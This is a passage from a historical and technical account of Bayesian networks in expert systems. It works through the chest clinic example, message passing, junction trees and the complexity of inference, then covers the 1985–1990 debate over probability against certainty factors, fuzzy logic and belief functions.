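Experts need not draw every arrow in a network from cause to effect. Heckerman points out that if Holmes preferred to estimate the probability of an earthquake given a newscast, he could reverse that arrow, and the program would still calculate whatever he wanted to know. The expert can also draw the graph before giving any numbers. Pearl thought this suited people well, because someone who hesitates to estimate a probability can usually say easily whether one thing depends on another.

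A network is also easier to revise than a list of combination rules. In the story with one caller, Heckerman and Horvitz have Holmes realise that it is 1 April, and that he played a trick on his neighbour the year before. The builder adds a node for April Fools' Day with an arrow to the phone call, and replaces only the phone call's table, which now needs four numbers instead of two. The probabilities for the alarm, the burglary, the earthquake and the newscast do not change. A system with a rule for every combination of observations would need twice as many rules.

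This is weaker modularity than the builders of rule-based systems had wanted. Someone who adds a variable must still work out which existing variables it affects and which affect it, and must revise the table of every variable that gains or loses a parent. But they can leave the other tables unchanged, because each describes only a variable's direct dependence on its parents.

The main drawback is the size of the tables. A yes/no variable with two yes/no parents needs four numbers, one with ten parents needs 1,024, and one with twenty needs more than a million. A fever has far more than twenty possible causes. Kim and Pearl saw this problem and proposed estimating the combined effect of several causes from the effect of each one alone. If an alarm misses 5% of burglaries and 80% of earthquakes, and the two act independently, it stays silent 4% of the time when both occur. It therefore sounds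 96% of the time, which is the 0.96 in Heckerman's table. This way of combining causes later became known as the noisy-OR.

Calculating the answers was a separate problem. Kim and Pearl's method updated every variable in a single pass, but only if the graph had no more than one path between any two variables. Pearl's slippery pavement example breaks this condition because the season affects the wet pavement through both rain and the sprinkler. If the nodes in such a network kept exchanging numbers, the same evidence could circulate around the loop indefinitely, and the probabilities would most likely never converge to consistent values.

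## The chest clinic network: computing with dependencies

According to Spiegelhalter, Dawid and colleagues (1993), two problems had made probability seem impractical for expert systems. The small tables of a Bayesian network solved only one of them. The other was computing probabilities for any combination of evidence, which Kim and Pearl's method could not do for graphs with more than one path between two variables.

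The statisticians Steffen Lauritzen and David Spiegelhalter found an exact method that can handle many such graphs. In *Local Computations with Probabilities on Graphical Structures* (1988), they demonstrated it on a fictitious chest clinic.

### Eight variables

A patient comes to the clinic short of breath. The cause may be tuberculosis, lung cancer, bronchitis, several of these or none. A recent visit to Asia makes tuberculosis more likely, and smoking makes lung cancer and bronchitis more likely. An abnormal chest X-ray suggests tuberculosis or lung cancer but does not distinguish between them. The network therefore has an extra variable, "TB or cancer", which is true if the patient has at least one of the two.

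| Variable | Parents | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Visit to Asia | None | 0.01 |
| Smoker | None | 0.5 |
| Tuberculosis | Visit to Asia | 0.05 after a visit, 0.01 otherwise |
| Lung cancer | Smoker | 0.1 for smokers, 0.01 for others |
| Bronchitis | Smoker | 0.6 for smokers, 0.3 for others |
| TB or cancer | Tuberculosis, lung cancer | 1 with either or both, 0 with neither |
| Abnormal X-ray | TB or cancer | 0.98 if true, 0.05 if false |
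| Breathlessness | TB or cancer, bronchitis | 0.9 with both, 0.7 with TB or cancer only, 0.8 with bronchitis only, 0.1 with neither |

The tables contain 18 numbers, compared with 255 for the full joint distribution. Four of the 18 are ones and zeros that follow from the definition of "TB or cancer", so an expert would have to estimate only 14.

The network has no arrow between lung cancer and bronchitis, so in the network the two are independent among smokers and among non-smokers. In the discussion printed with Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter's paper, Ian Pratt of the University of Manchester objected that smokers with lung cancer are more likely to be heavy smokers, and heavy smokers are more likely to have bronchitis. Suppose that half of smokers are heavy smokers, with an 18% chance of lung cancer and an 80% chance of bronchitis, and that light smokers have chances of 2% and 40%. The averages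 match the table, but 76% of smokers with lung cancer would have bronchitis instead of 60%. Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter agreed that combining categories in this way destroys the independence. A builder can correct this by dividing smokers into finer groups or adding an arrow.

### A breathless smoker

Calculating how likely a breathless smoker is to have lung cancer also requires the probability of tuberculosis, which can cause breathlessness too. If the patient's travel history is unknown, the probability of tuberculosis is 0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0104, because 1% of patients have recently visited Asia, and tuberculosis has a probability of 5% in those patients and 1% in the rest.

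For a smoker with lung cancer, "TB or cancer" is true, so the probability of breathlessness depends only on bronchitis. It is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.82. For a smoker without lung cancer, it is also 0.82 if the patient has tuberculosis, but 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52 otherwise. Weighting these by the probability of tuberculosis gives 0.523. Bayes' theorem then gives:

P(lung cancer | smoker, breathless) = (0.1 × 0.82) / (0.1 × 0.82 + 0.9 × 0.523) = 0.148

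Suppose a further test shows whether the patient has bronchitis. The same calculation gives an 11.1% chance of lung cancer if it confirms bronchitis and 42.3% if it rules bronchitis out. This is explaining away, as with the earthquake and the burglar alarm. But the effect of the test depends on what the doctor already knows:

| What the doctor knows | Lung cancer before the test | Bronchitis confirmed | Bronchitis ruled out |
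|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.5% | 7.0% | 4.3% |
| The patient smokes | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| The patient smokes and is breathless | 14.8% | 11.1% | 42.3% |

With no other information, bronchitis makes lung cancer more likely because it suggests that the patient smokes. Once the doctor knows that the patient smokes, bronchitis doesn't change the probability of lung cancer. If the patient is also breathless, bronchitis makes lung cancer less likely. No rule with a fixed certainty factor could cover all three cases.

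### Passing messages

Larger networks need a systematic way to do such calculations. Pearl (1986), in *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks*, illustrates message passing with a murder case. One of three suspects is the killer, and the testimony so far gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 of being guilty. The police have the weapon, which has fingerprints on it. There is a 0.8 probability that the killer was the last person to hold it, and a 0.1 probability for each of the other two suspects. The graph is a chain from killer to last holder to laboratory report.

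Messages travel both ways along each arrow. The message from a cause to its effect gives the probability of each value of the cause, based on all the evidence except what came from that effect. Combining the probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 with the table for the last holder gives the first suspect a probability of 0.66 of having held the weapon last (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1), and the others 0.17 each.

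The message from an effect to its cause gives the probability of the evidence on the effect's side for each value of the cause. Suppose the laboratory's report has a probability of 0.8 if the prints belong to the first suspect, 0.6 if they belong to the second and 0.5 if they belong to the third. Averaging over who held the weapon last gives the report a probability of 0.75 if the first suspect is the killer, 0.61 if the second is and 0.54 if the third is. Multiplying these by the probabilities from the testimony, and rescaling the results to add up to 1, gives the suspects probabilities of 0.84, 0.09 and 0.08 of being the killer.

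The first suspect then produces an alibi that is only a tenth as likely if he is guilty as if he is innocent. The program should multiply the original probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 by the fingerprint message and by the alibi's 0.1, 1 and 1. That gives 0.34, 0.35 and 0.31, so the second suspect is now slightly more likely than the first to be guilty.

Pearl warns that sending a belief back to the variable that helped produce it would mean "counting the same evidence twice". The printed example contains a mistake of this kind. It uses the 0.84 as the first suspect's starting probability and multiplies by the fingerprint message again. This leaves the first suspect as the most probable, at 0.40, against 0.33 and 0.26 for the others.

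The method gives exact probabilities in any tree, and in any graph with at most one path between any two variables. When a variable has several parents, the message to one parent also depends on the current support for the others, which is how one cause can explain away another. If all the variables update at the same time, new evidence has its full effect in no more steps than there are links in the longest path.

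### Two paths from smoking to breathlessness

The chest clinic graph has two paths from smoking to breathlessness, one through lung cancer and "TB or cancer" and the other through bronchitis. If the doctor knows whether the patient smokes, the two paths don't make message passing inaccurate, because the known value blocks any message from one path to the other. Message passing would therefore give the correct 14.8% for the breathless smoker.

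Message passing fails for a breathless patient whose smoking history is unknown. Breathlessness supports lung cancer directly, which alone would raise its probability from 5.5% to 9.9%. It also makes bronchitis more likely, which makes smoking more likely and so raises the probability of lung cancer further. The messages combine these two kinds of support as if they came from separate observations. In this network they converge after a few rounds to a probability of 11.5% for lung cancer, when the correct answer is 10.3%.

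Separate messages about lung cancer and bronchitis also cannot convey how often the two occur together. Because smoking causes both, they occur together in 3.15% of patients, compared with the 2.48% expected if they were independent.

Pearl suggested several remedies, including conditioning. The program passes messages once assuming that the patient smokes and once assuming that the patient doesn't. Breathlessness raises the probability of smoking to 63.4%. The probability of lung cancer is 14.8% if the patient smokes and 2.4% otherwise, and weighting these by the probabilities of smoking and not smoking gives the correct 10.3%.

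In a network with many loops, the program may have to make assumptions about many variables at once. Each additional yes/no variable doubles the number of cases, so 20 of them produce more than a million cases. Suermondt and Cooper (1990) showed in *Probabilistic Inference in Multiply Connected Belief Networks Using Loop Cutsets* that choosing the best set of variables is itself a hard problem, and gave a quick method for finding a small set.

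### Turning the graph into a tree of clusters

Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter's method groups the variables into overlapping clusters that form a tree, and passes messages between clusters instead of single variables.

The first step is to link any unlinked parents of the same variable, which is known as "marrying" the parents. The result is called the moral graph. In the chest clinic, this adds a link between tuberculosis and lung cancer and another between "TB or cancer" and bronchitis. The second link is needed because breathlessness, "TB or cancer" and bronchitis share a probability table, so some cluster must contain all three. The program then turns the arrows into plain lines, since the probability tables already contain the information it needs.

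The next step is triangulation, which adds a line across every loop of four or more variables that doesn't already have one. The chest clinic has one such loop, from smoking to lung cancer to "TB or cancer" to bronchitis and back to smoking. A line between lung cancer and bronchitis divides it into two triangles. Without this line, the clusters would form a ring, and evidence could still circulate.

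The clusters are the largest groups in which every variable has a line to every other. Such a group is called a clique. The University of Oxford's *Junction Trees and Message Passing* lists six for this network:

- visit to Asia, tuberculosis
- tuberculosis, lung cancer, TB or cancer
- lung cancer, TB or cancer, bronchitis
- smoker, lung cancer, bronchitis
- TB or cancer, bronchitis, breathlessness
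- TB or cancer, abnormal X-ray

The program joins the clusters into a junction tree, in which any variable shared by two clusters also belongs to every cluster on the path between them. It puts each original probability table into one cluster that contains all the table's variables. In the chest clinic, the third cluster on the list can serve as the centre. It receives no table of its own and starts with a 1 in every cell.

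For the breathless patient with an unknown smoking history, the program first sends messages towards the centre. The smoking cluster adds up its entries for smokers and non-smokers, and sends the probability of each combination of lung cancer and bronchitis. The tuberculosis clusters send the probability of "TB or cancer" with and without lung cancer. The breathlessness cluster sends the probability that the patient would be breathless in each case. The X-ray cluster has no evidence to contribute. Multiplying the messages gives:

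| Lung cancer | TB or cancer | Bronchitis | From smoking | From tuberculosis | From breathlessness | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.0315 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.0284 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 0.0235 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.0165 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.4185 | 0.0104 | 0.9 | 0.0039 |
| No | Yes | No | 0.5265 | 0.0104 | 0.7 | 0.0038 |
| No | No | Yes | 0.4185 | 0.9896 | 0.8 | 0.3313 |
| No | No | No | 0.5265 | 0.9896 | 0.1 | 0.0521 |

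The products add up to 0.436, the probability that a patient is breathless. The two rows with lung cancer account for 0.0448 of this, or 10.3%. The answer is exact because the message from the smoking cluster includes the 3.15% of patients who have both diseases.

A second round of messages goes from the centre back to the other clusters. The program divides each message by the one that came the other way, so no cluster receives its own evidence back. Every cluster then holds correct probabilities for its variables. For this patient, the probability of smoking is 63.4%, of bronchitis 83.4% and of tuberculosis 1.9%. Two rounds are enough for all eight variables, however many findings the doctor has entered.

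The junction tree refined Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter's original version, which arranged the clusters in an ordered list. Finn Jensen proposed the tree in the printed discussion of their paper. Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter welcomed it as more flexible, and colleagues at Aalborg University were already building it into HUGIN, a general program for Bayesian networks. They also apologised to another contributor, the geneticist Alun Thomas, who complained that the paper had overlooked "peeling", a closely related method that geneticists had used since the 1970s to calculate probabilities in family trees with intermarriage.

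### What governs the cost

The six clusters have 40 table entries in total, compared with 256 in the joint table. The University of Oxford notes also give the number of operations needed to find the probability of lung cancer given any combination of travel, smoking, X-ray result and breathlessness. Adding up the terms directly takes 1,504 operations, while doing each sum as early as possible takes 240. The saving grows quickly with the size of the network.

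The amount of computation depends mainly on the largest cluster, because each additional yes/no variable doubles the size of that cluster's table. Computation can be fast even in a network with hundreds of variables if its clusters are small. Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter's realistic example was MUNIN, a program for diagnosing nerve and muscle disorders, whose network for a single muscle had 25 variables and no cluster larger than four. Max Henrion pointed out in the discussion that MUNIN's clusters were this small partly because it treated its diseases as one variable with 11 mutually exclusive values. If the network allowed patients to have several diseases at once, each disease would need its own variable and the clusters would grow.

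Clusters can be large even when each variable has few parents. Greg Cooper suggested that lattices might be a problem. In a square grid of 30 by 30 yes/no variables, each with at most two parents, the conditional probability tables contain fewer than 3,600 numbers in total. But every triangulation of the grid has a cluster of at least 31 variables, whose table has more than two billion entries.

Augustine Kong, another contributor, argued that a program should choose the extra lines to keep the largest cluster small, rather than to add as few lines as possible. The best choice is hard to find by either standard, so programs use quick methods that usually find a reasonable one.

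### Why no method is always fast

Cooper showed that these difficulties were not limited to one algorithm by proving that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, a result he circulated in 1987 and published in 1990. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as a large class of problems, including many in scheduling and logic, for which nobody has found a method that is fast in every case.

The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle has a list of statements, each true or false, and a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The question is whether any choice of true and false meets all the conditions. In the network, each statement is a variable with a probability of 1/2 of being true. Each condition is a variable whose parents are the three statements it mentions. Further variables combine the conditions two at a time, until a final variable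 is true only if all of them hold. With *n* statements, the probability that the final variable is true is the number of solutions divided by 2ⁿ. This probability is above zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast method for every network would also solve every such puzzle quickly.

An approximate answer is not always easier to get. An estimate guaranteed to be within a factor of two of the true probability is zero only if the true probability is zero, so it would also solve the puzzle. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that, when there is evidence, even guaranteeing that the error stays within a fixed margin smaller than 0.5 is NP-hard.

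These results concern the worst case over all possible networks. *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks* points out that some algorithms take far less than exponential time on certain classes of network. Cooper hoped that a set of practical methods would eventually cover most real applications.

### Sampling, loops and shortcuts

A practical alternative is to simulate patients. The program chooses a value for each variable at random, using the variable's table and the values already chosen for its parents, and repeats this thousands of times. With 10,000 simulated patients, the proportion who have lung cancer will usually be within one percentage point of the true probability.

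Evidence makes this harder, because only the simulated patients who match it are relevant. About one chest clinic patient in 470 is a breathless smoker who has visited Asia and has a clear X-ray, so 10,000 simulations leave about 21. The true probability of tuberculosis in this group is 0.2%, and most samples of 21 would contain no case. In the discussion, A. R. Thatcher had proposed that a clinic could look up matching patients in its records instead of using the network. His method would also have found too few matching patients, and the clinic could not have generated more.

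Pearl described a sampling method that discards no simulations. The program fixes the observed variables and repeatedly redraws each of the others at random, given the current values of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. Each value eventually turns up in proportion to its probability given the observations, but this can take a very long time.

The method can also fail completely if a network contains certainties, as the chest clinic does. If "TB or cancer" is false, neither disease can become true. While both diseases are false, "TB or cancer" cannot become true. The program would therefore keep whichever value of "TB or cancer" it started with. MultiBUGS's *Asia*, a version of the network for a widely used family of sampling programs, avoids this by calculating "TB or cancer" from the two diseases instead of drawing it at random.

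Another approach, now called loopy propagation, is to pass messages round the loops anyway and accept an approximate answer. Pearl expected the messages to circulate indefinitely. Frank Kelly, a Cambridge mathematician who opened the discussion, was more optimistic, because similar approximations had often worked well in statistical physics and in models of communication networks. The chest clinic supports both views to some extent, because the messages settle quickly, but on 11.5% instead of 10.3%. The messages are not guaranteed to settle in general, and when they do, the result doesn't show how large the error is.

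A program can also simplify the network for the question at hand. Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter suggested keeping only the variables in the question or the evidence, along with their ancestors. If nobody has taken an X-ray, for example, the program can drop the X-ray variable without changing the probability of any disease. Evidence may also remove loops. Once the doctor knows whether the patient smokes, the extra line between lung cancer and bronchitis is unnecessary.

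Rule-based programs had avoided these problems because combining two certainty factors takes the same small amount of work however the hypotheses are related. With the clustering method, a program could include the dependencies and still compute exact answers quickly, as long as the clusters stayed small. MUNIN's clusters were small enough, but Cooper noted that it covered only a small part of medicine. In QMR, a much broader medical program, some findings had as many as 150 possible causes, and Henrion calculated that marrying all the causes of one such finding would create a cluster with 2¹⁵¹ combinations.

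## The dispute over probability in artificial intelligence, 1985 to 1990

When Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter published their method in 1988, many researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) still doubted that their programs should use probability. The doubts went back at least to 1969, when John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes proposed that programs should represent knowledge as sentences in formal logic. They expected that some sentences would eventually have to be about the probabilities of events. But they objected to attaching a probability to every sentence, partly because it was unclear how to do so for statements containing words like "all" and "some". They also pointed out that the information needed to assign the numbers is "not ordinarily available".

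McCarthy and Hayes illustrated the approach they preferred with a telephone call. Someone who looks up a friend's number and dials it will normally get to talk to the friend. But the page may be missing from the directory, or the telephone system may be out of order, and no programmer could list every exception. McCarthy and Hayes tentatively suggested including the word "normally" in the rule, so that the program could conclude that the conversation will "probably" take place unless it knows of an obstacle. Such a rule needs no numbers, but it does not let the program distinguish a slight risk of failure from a serious one.

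Many AI researchers shared this preference for symbols over numbers. Henrion and colleagues add that many who worked on rule-based expert systems had little exposure to probability and decision theory, or little interest in them. When these researchers needed numbers, they mostly used certainty factors. In *The Rational and Computational Scope of Probabilistic Rule-Based Expert Systems*, Schocken (1986) thought certainty factors were the most widely used method in applied expert systems, mainly because popular tools such as EMYCIN and Texas Instruments' Personal Consultant included them.

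### Cheeseman's defence

In 1985 a group of researchers who felt that probability was not being considered fairly held the first meeting on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. According to Parsons, writing in *The Knowledge Engineering Review*, most of the field then believed that probabilistic methods needed too much computation and data for realistic applications. The group's views met with a "somewhat frosty reception".

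Peter Cheeseman of SRI International, where PROSPECTOR had been built, was the bluntest of them. His *In Defense of Probability* (1985) argued that certainty factors, fuzzy logic and the other new schemes were all unnecessary. He compared the paper to Hayes's "In Defence of Logic" (1977), which had made a similar complaint about new languages for representing knowledge.

Cheeseman thought most objections to probability came from defining it as a frequency, a definition that made it useless for combinations of symptoms doctors had rarely seen. He instead defined it as a measure of belief in a proposition, given particular evidence, so two people with different information can reasonably give different probabilities.

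Cheeseman used the definition to answer an argument for certainty factors. MYCIN's builders had reported that an expert might accept that three observations supported *Streptococcus* to degree 0.7, but not that they supported "not *Streptococcus*" to degree 0.3. Cheeseman replied that including the prior resolves the puzzle. If the prior is 0.01, the observations raise the probability of *Streptococcus* to 0.7 and lower the probability of "not *Streptococcus*" from 0.99 to 0.3, so they are evidence against "not *Streptococcus*" even though its probability is still 0.3.

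Another objection was that a single number cannot show how much someone knows. Cheeseman imagined a black box that produces digits. Before seeing any, an observer assigns a probability of 0.1 to the next digit being a 7. After 10,000 digits, in which each has appeared equally often and in no noticeable order, the probability is still 0.1, but the observer has learned that further digits are unlikely to change the estimate much. A second number, such as a standard deviation, can express this, and would now be about 0.003. Cheeseman argued that the 0.1 is enough for an immediate decision, and that the second number matters when deciding whether to collect more evidence.

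He also cited a result by R. T. Cox. If a program represents belief by a single number, and the numbers agree with logic, don't depend on the order of the evidence, and meet a few similar conditions, they must follow the laws of probability. This is a strong argument against certainty factors as Shortliffe and Buchanan first defined them, since the order of the evidence could change the result. It is weaker against someone who rejects using a single number to represent belief.

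Cheeseman's approach was weakest where there was little information. He recommended spreading belief evenly over the possibilities, but the result depends on how one describes them. For a ship lost in the Atlantic, treating equal areas as equally probable implies that the ship is more likely to be at a latitude where the ocean is wide, but treating all latitudes as equally probable does not. Cheeseman accepted that complex cases need careful analysis to find suitable priors.

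He treated dependencies in the same way. If nothing is known about how two findings interact, he thought a program should assume they are conditionally independent and take failed predictions as a sign of a missing dependency. That is a reasonable default, but experts often know how findings interact. Clancey, for example, could explain why a cloudy sky is more informative in summer. The programs of the time had no convenient way to represent such knowledge.

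### Fuzzy logic

Lotfi Zadeh, who invented fuzzy sets, argued that probability theory was not sufficient for AI because some statements are vague as well as uncertain. Someone may know exactly how tall Bill is and still hesitate to call him tall. In fuzzy set theory, Bill belongs to the set of tall men to some degree between 0 and 1. The degree might be 0 at four feet and 1 at seven feet, and rise smoothly in between.

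In *Probabilistic vs. Fuzzy Reasoning* (1985), Cheeseman replied that the fuzzy approaches used the same representation as probability and had merely filled a gap left by the frequency definition. In *A Framework for Comparing Uncertain Inference Systems to Probability* (1985), Wise and Henrion suggested one way to translate between the two, by reading a fuzzy degree of 0.7 for "Bill is tall" as a 70% probability that an expert would call him tall. Jim Baldwin, an engineer who supported fuzzy methods, similarly read the degree as a vote in which 70% of people would call Bill tall.

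Like PROSPECTOR, fuzzy logic usually takes the lower number for "and". In probability terms, this rule assumes that the conditions are dependent and overlap as much as possible. If Bill is tall to degree 0.5, the rule also makes him "tall and not tall" to degree 0.5. That may be a fair description of a borderline case, but it is no use for a diagnosis such as appendicitis, which the patient either has or does not have. Zadeh was right about vague language, but most of the uncertainty in the diagnostic programs was about facts.

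### Belief functions

The Dempster-Shafer theory, named after Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer, was a response to the problem of missing numbers. It assigns weight to sets of possibilities as well as to single ones, so a program can leave some belief uncommitted. Shafer (1985), in *Probability Judgment in Artificial Intelligence*, traced arguments of this kind to George Hooper and James Bernoulli, both born before Thomas Bayes.

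In Shafer's example, someone asks Fred whether the streets are icy, and he says no. Fred speaks carefully and truthfully 80% of the time, and otherwise says whatever comes into his head. A belief function gives 0.8 to "not icy" and 0 to "icy", and leaves 0.2 uncommitted because a careless answer is no evidence either way. Bayes' theorem requires two more numbers, the prior probability of ice and the probability that a careless Fred would say no.

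These numbers can matter a great deal. Suppose that when Fred is careless, he says no half the time. Overall, he then says no with probability 0.9 if the streets are clear and 0.1 if they are icy. If ice was as likely as not beforehand, his answer makes it 90% likely that the streets are clear. If a hard frost had already made ice 90% likely, the answer is 50%. Someone using a belief function could add the frost as separate evidence, but could not tell from the 0.8 alone that it was needed.

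Wise and Henrion also objected that there is always some small chance that Fred was careful and truthful but the streets are icy anyway, perhaps because he misheard the question or the temperature has since dropped. If the analysis allows for this chance, however small, a careful and truthful answer no longer guarantees that the streets are clear, and the belief in "not icy" drops from 0.8 to 0. A defender could keep the belief close to 0.8 by counting such mishaps among Fred's unreliable answers, but someone would then have to estimate how often they happen, which the theory was supposed to make unnecessary.

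Belief functions can also require an enormous number of weights. Five yes/no variables have 32 combinations of values, and a belief function may assign a weight to any of the more than four billion sets of these combinations. Simple special cases need far fewer weights, but a method intended for situations with too little information could require more numbers than a full probability table.

### Endorsements and the case for several methods

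Paul Cohen wanted programs to record the reasons for believing or doubting something, which he called endorsements. A program that keeps only a number for a belief cannot revise that number sensibly when one of the reasons turns out to be false, because the number does not show where the belief came from. With a record of sources, a program could detect that two news reports of deaths at Chernobyl relied on the same interview.

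Cheeseman agreed that programs should keep such records but did not accept that they could replace numbers. A program without numbers might identify the most probable explanation, but it could not report that even this explanation was very unlikely. Someone who could reject all the explanations needs to know that, though someone who has to choose one may not.

Cohen's broader complaint appears in *Responses to "An AI view of the treatment of uncertainty"* (Clark, Baldwin and colleagues), a set of replies to a 1988 survey by Alessandro Saffiotti. He thought research on uncertainty dealt almost entirely with updating beliefs and neglected planning, design and robotics, where the important question is what to do when one is unsure. This was a fair criticism of the workshops' priorities, but a diagnostic program does have to update beliefs.

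Several of the other contributors favoured using different methods for different problems. Even Spiegelhalter, who co-wrote the chest clinic paper, wrote that probability was not appropriate for everything that people call uncertainty. But Dominic Clark, who edited the replies, found no agreed classification of problems that would show which method to use for each. The statistician Dennis Lindley rejected the whole approach. In *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence* (Lindley, 1987), he challenged supporters of the other methods to name anything they could do that probability could not do better.

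### Testing whether the method matters

Many people who built expert systems thought the dispute had little practical importance, because the knowledge in the rules mattered more than how a program combined the numbers. The experiment in which Clancey and Cooper rounded MYCIN's certainty factors seemed to support them. But Wise and Henrion could find no experiments that compared the conclusions of different methods, so they designed a procedure for comparing them.

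They stated a set of rules as probabilities, converted these into the numbers used by the method they were testing, ran the method, and converted its conclusions back into probabilities. To get the correct answers, they started from the joint distribution that agrees with the rules and otherwise assumes as little as possible. They then changed this distribution as little as possible to fit the evidence, a procedure called minimum cross-entropy updating. When the evidence is certain, this gives the same answer as Bayes' theorem.

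Wise and Henrion's first trial used nine rules for diagnosing accidents at a nuclear reactor. They added the assumptions that there was a 95% chance of exactly one accident and a 1% chance of none. In the test for which they printed results, the average error for the intermediate conclusions was 0.36 for fuzzy logic, 0.24 for MYCIN's method and 0.08 for a simple probability method that assumed independence. But for the accidents themselves, the simple method's error rose to 0.34, probably because the four types of accident were almost mutually exclusive, a dependency the method ignored. They offered this example only as an illustration.

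Wise (1986), in *Experimentally Comparing Uncertain Inference Systems to Probability*, carried out a larger study with 36 small sets of rules. He gave each piece of evidence probabilities close to 0.05, 0.35, 0.65 and 0.95 and tried every combination. A score of 1 meant a perfect answer, 0 an answer no better than a random guess, and −1 the worst possible answer. MYCIN's average score over a set of rules ranged from 0.517 to 0.998. The lowest average for a method that assumed conditional independence was 0.643. Three other methods, including PROSPECTOR's and fuzzy logic, did no better than guessing on at least one set.

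Wise also found individual cases where MYCIN was badly wrong. Suppose a rule requires two unrelated conditions, one with a prior of 95% and the other with a prior of 5%. The probability that both hold is about 5%, and it should rise to 95% if the second condition turns out to be true. But MYCIN takes the lower of the two certainty factors, which is 0 because there is no new evidence about the first condition, so the probability stays at about 5%.

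Errors could also cancel. MYCIN drew no conclusion from a rule whose premise was probably false. Wise built a version that corrected this, and its lowest average fell to 0.011. When the evidence was mixed, the corrected program often adjusted its degrees of belief too far in the wrong direction, while the original left them unchanged. Wise calculated that in Shortliffe's published examples, MYCIN changed its degrees of belief by only about half the correct amount. He concluded that its handling of "and", "or" and chains of rules mattered more in practice than the much-debated formula for combining separate rules.

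These results show that the choice of method can matter a great deal, but not how often it does in real programs. The standard of comparison also favoured methods based on conditional independence. In some of Wise's rule sets, the starting distribution included no assumptions beyond the rules, which made the evidence exactly conditionally independent.

### Tuning the numbers

System builders could fairly reply to such experiments that they did not derive certainty factors from a definition, but adjusted them until the program gave sensible answers. In *The Role of Tuning Uncertain Inference Systems*, Wise, Perrin and colleagues (1987) therefore gave each method the best possible numbers. Most of the team worked at McDonnell Douglas, and some had taken part in the 1986 study of PROSPECTOR's errors.

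They generated 109 random networks, each with two pieces of evidence and one conclusion, and posed 25 problems for each network. A computer then searched for the settings that brought each method as close as possible to the correct answers. For comparison, they included a linear equation, which simply adds a fixed amount for each piece of evidence:

| Method | Numbers to set | Average error | Error on the worst network |
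|---|---|---|---|
| Linear equation | 3 | 0.048 | 0.152 |
| MYCIN | 5 | 0.048 | 0.156 |
| PROSPECTOR | 7 | 0.047 | 0.148 |
| Independence model | 4 | 0.006 | 0.036 |

With ideal tuning, the two famous methods were no better than the linear equation, and they failed on the same networks as it did. All three were accurate when the effects of the two pieces of evidence simply added up, and became less accurate the further a network departed from that pattern.

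The "independence model" is misleadingly named, because it can represent any interaction between the two pieces of evidence. It stores a separate probability of the conclusion for each of their four combinations. It assumes only that the two pieces occur independently, which matters when the user is unsure about them. Its success is therefore evidence for representing interactions, though its table, like others of this kind, grows too large as evidence is added.

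### Systems built by sixty people

Supporters of rules could still argue that people found rules more natural, and that this made up for less accurate arithmetic. In *Comparing Expert Systems Built Using Different Uncertain Inference Systems*, Vaughan, Perrin and colleagues (1989) tested this argument with 60 volunteers from McDonnell Douglas, ranging from newcomers to experienced builders of expert systems.

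The volunteers first learned to diagnose an imaginary machine from its temperature and pressure. The machine had a 90% chance of being faulty if both readings were high, 20% if only one was, and 10% if neither was. The volunteers saw case after case, with the correct answer each time, until they were right about 85% of the time, which is close to the best possible. Ten people were then assigned at random to each of six methods. They built a small expert system, adjusted it until they were satisfied, and ran it on 30 new cases:

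| Method | Correct when the readings agreed | Correct when only one was high |
|---|---|---|
| EMYCIN | 90% | 31% |
| PROSPECTOR | 85% | 26% |
| Independence model | 87% | 74% |
| Linear equation | 85% | 53% |
| Fuzzy logic | 84% | 57% |
| Dempster-Shafer | 93% | 60% |

When only one reading was high, a program that always answered "working" would have been right about 80% of the time. The systems built with EMYCIN and PROSPECTOR were right less than half the time. Their builders' own judgment was better, since during training they had been no more likely than the other volunteers to diagnose a fault in such cases.

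The machine was hard to describe with separate rules because the two readings interact. One high reading raises the probability of a fault from 10% to 20%, but two raise it to 90%, not the 30% that adding their effects would give. Both rule-based methods allowed a rule for "high temperature and high pressure", but the volunteers had to choose a strength for it that worked together with the strengths of the other rules. Vaughan and colleagues found that the volunteers made the rules for a single high reading much too strong. They suggested that people found it hard to see how the numbers in different rules affected one another. With the independence model, the volunteers judged each combination directly.

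Every method produced at least one very accurate system, so it was possible to succeed with the rules. Vaughan and colleagues also acknowledged that two readings and a short training session fall far short of a specialist's years of experience. The study used the simplest problem with an interaction to test the claim that rules are intuitive, and most of the people who used rules got it wrong. *The empirical accuracy of uncertain inference models* reviewed several such studies and advised caution with some commercial tools for building expert systems.

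None of these experiments used a real expert system. Heckerman had begun to fill that gap in 1988 by comparing three methods on lymph-node diagnoses.

### How opinion moved

During these experiments, AI researchers were also learning from decision analysis, a profession that had applied probability to business and government decisions since the 1960s. Decision analysts had a working answer to McCarthy and Hayes's question about where the numbers would come from. They interviewed experts, using what psychologists had learned about the judgements people make well. They varied each number to see whether it changed the recommended decision, and concentrated on those that did. Henrion and colleagues point out that even rough priors can be useful. For example, mononucleosis and Hodgkin's disease can look alike in a lymph-node biopsy, but mononucleosis is far more common.

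Several of these groups came together at Stanford. Ronald Howard, who had developed influence diagrams with Matheson, taught decision analysis there. Heckerman and Horvitz worked there in medical computing, and Shortliffe had built MYCIN there. Statisticians such as Lindley, Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter also joined the discussion. In his 1988 book, Pearl explained why uncertain rules fail and gave researchers a method to use instead, which earlier defences of probability had mostly lacked.

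Opinion changed gradually. In 1991 Henrion and colleagues described a "recent resurgence of interest" in probability, but wrote that it was still widely considered intractable and inadequate. Shortliffe's own views had changed in stages. He contributed to a chapter on the Dempster-Shafer theory for the 1984 book about MYCIN. In their joint 1992 paper in a medical AI journal, he and Heckerman called Bayesian networks a "promising approach" to building practical systems.

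### Why it took so long

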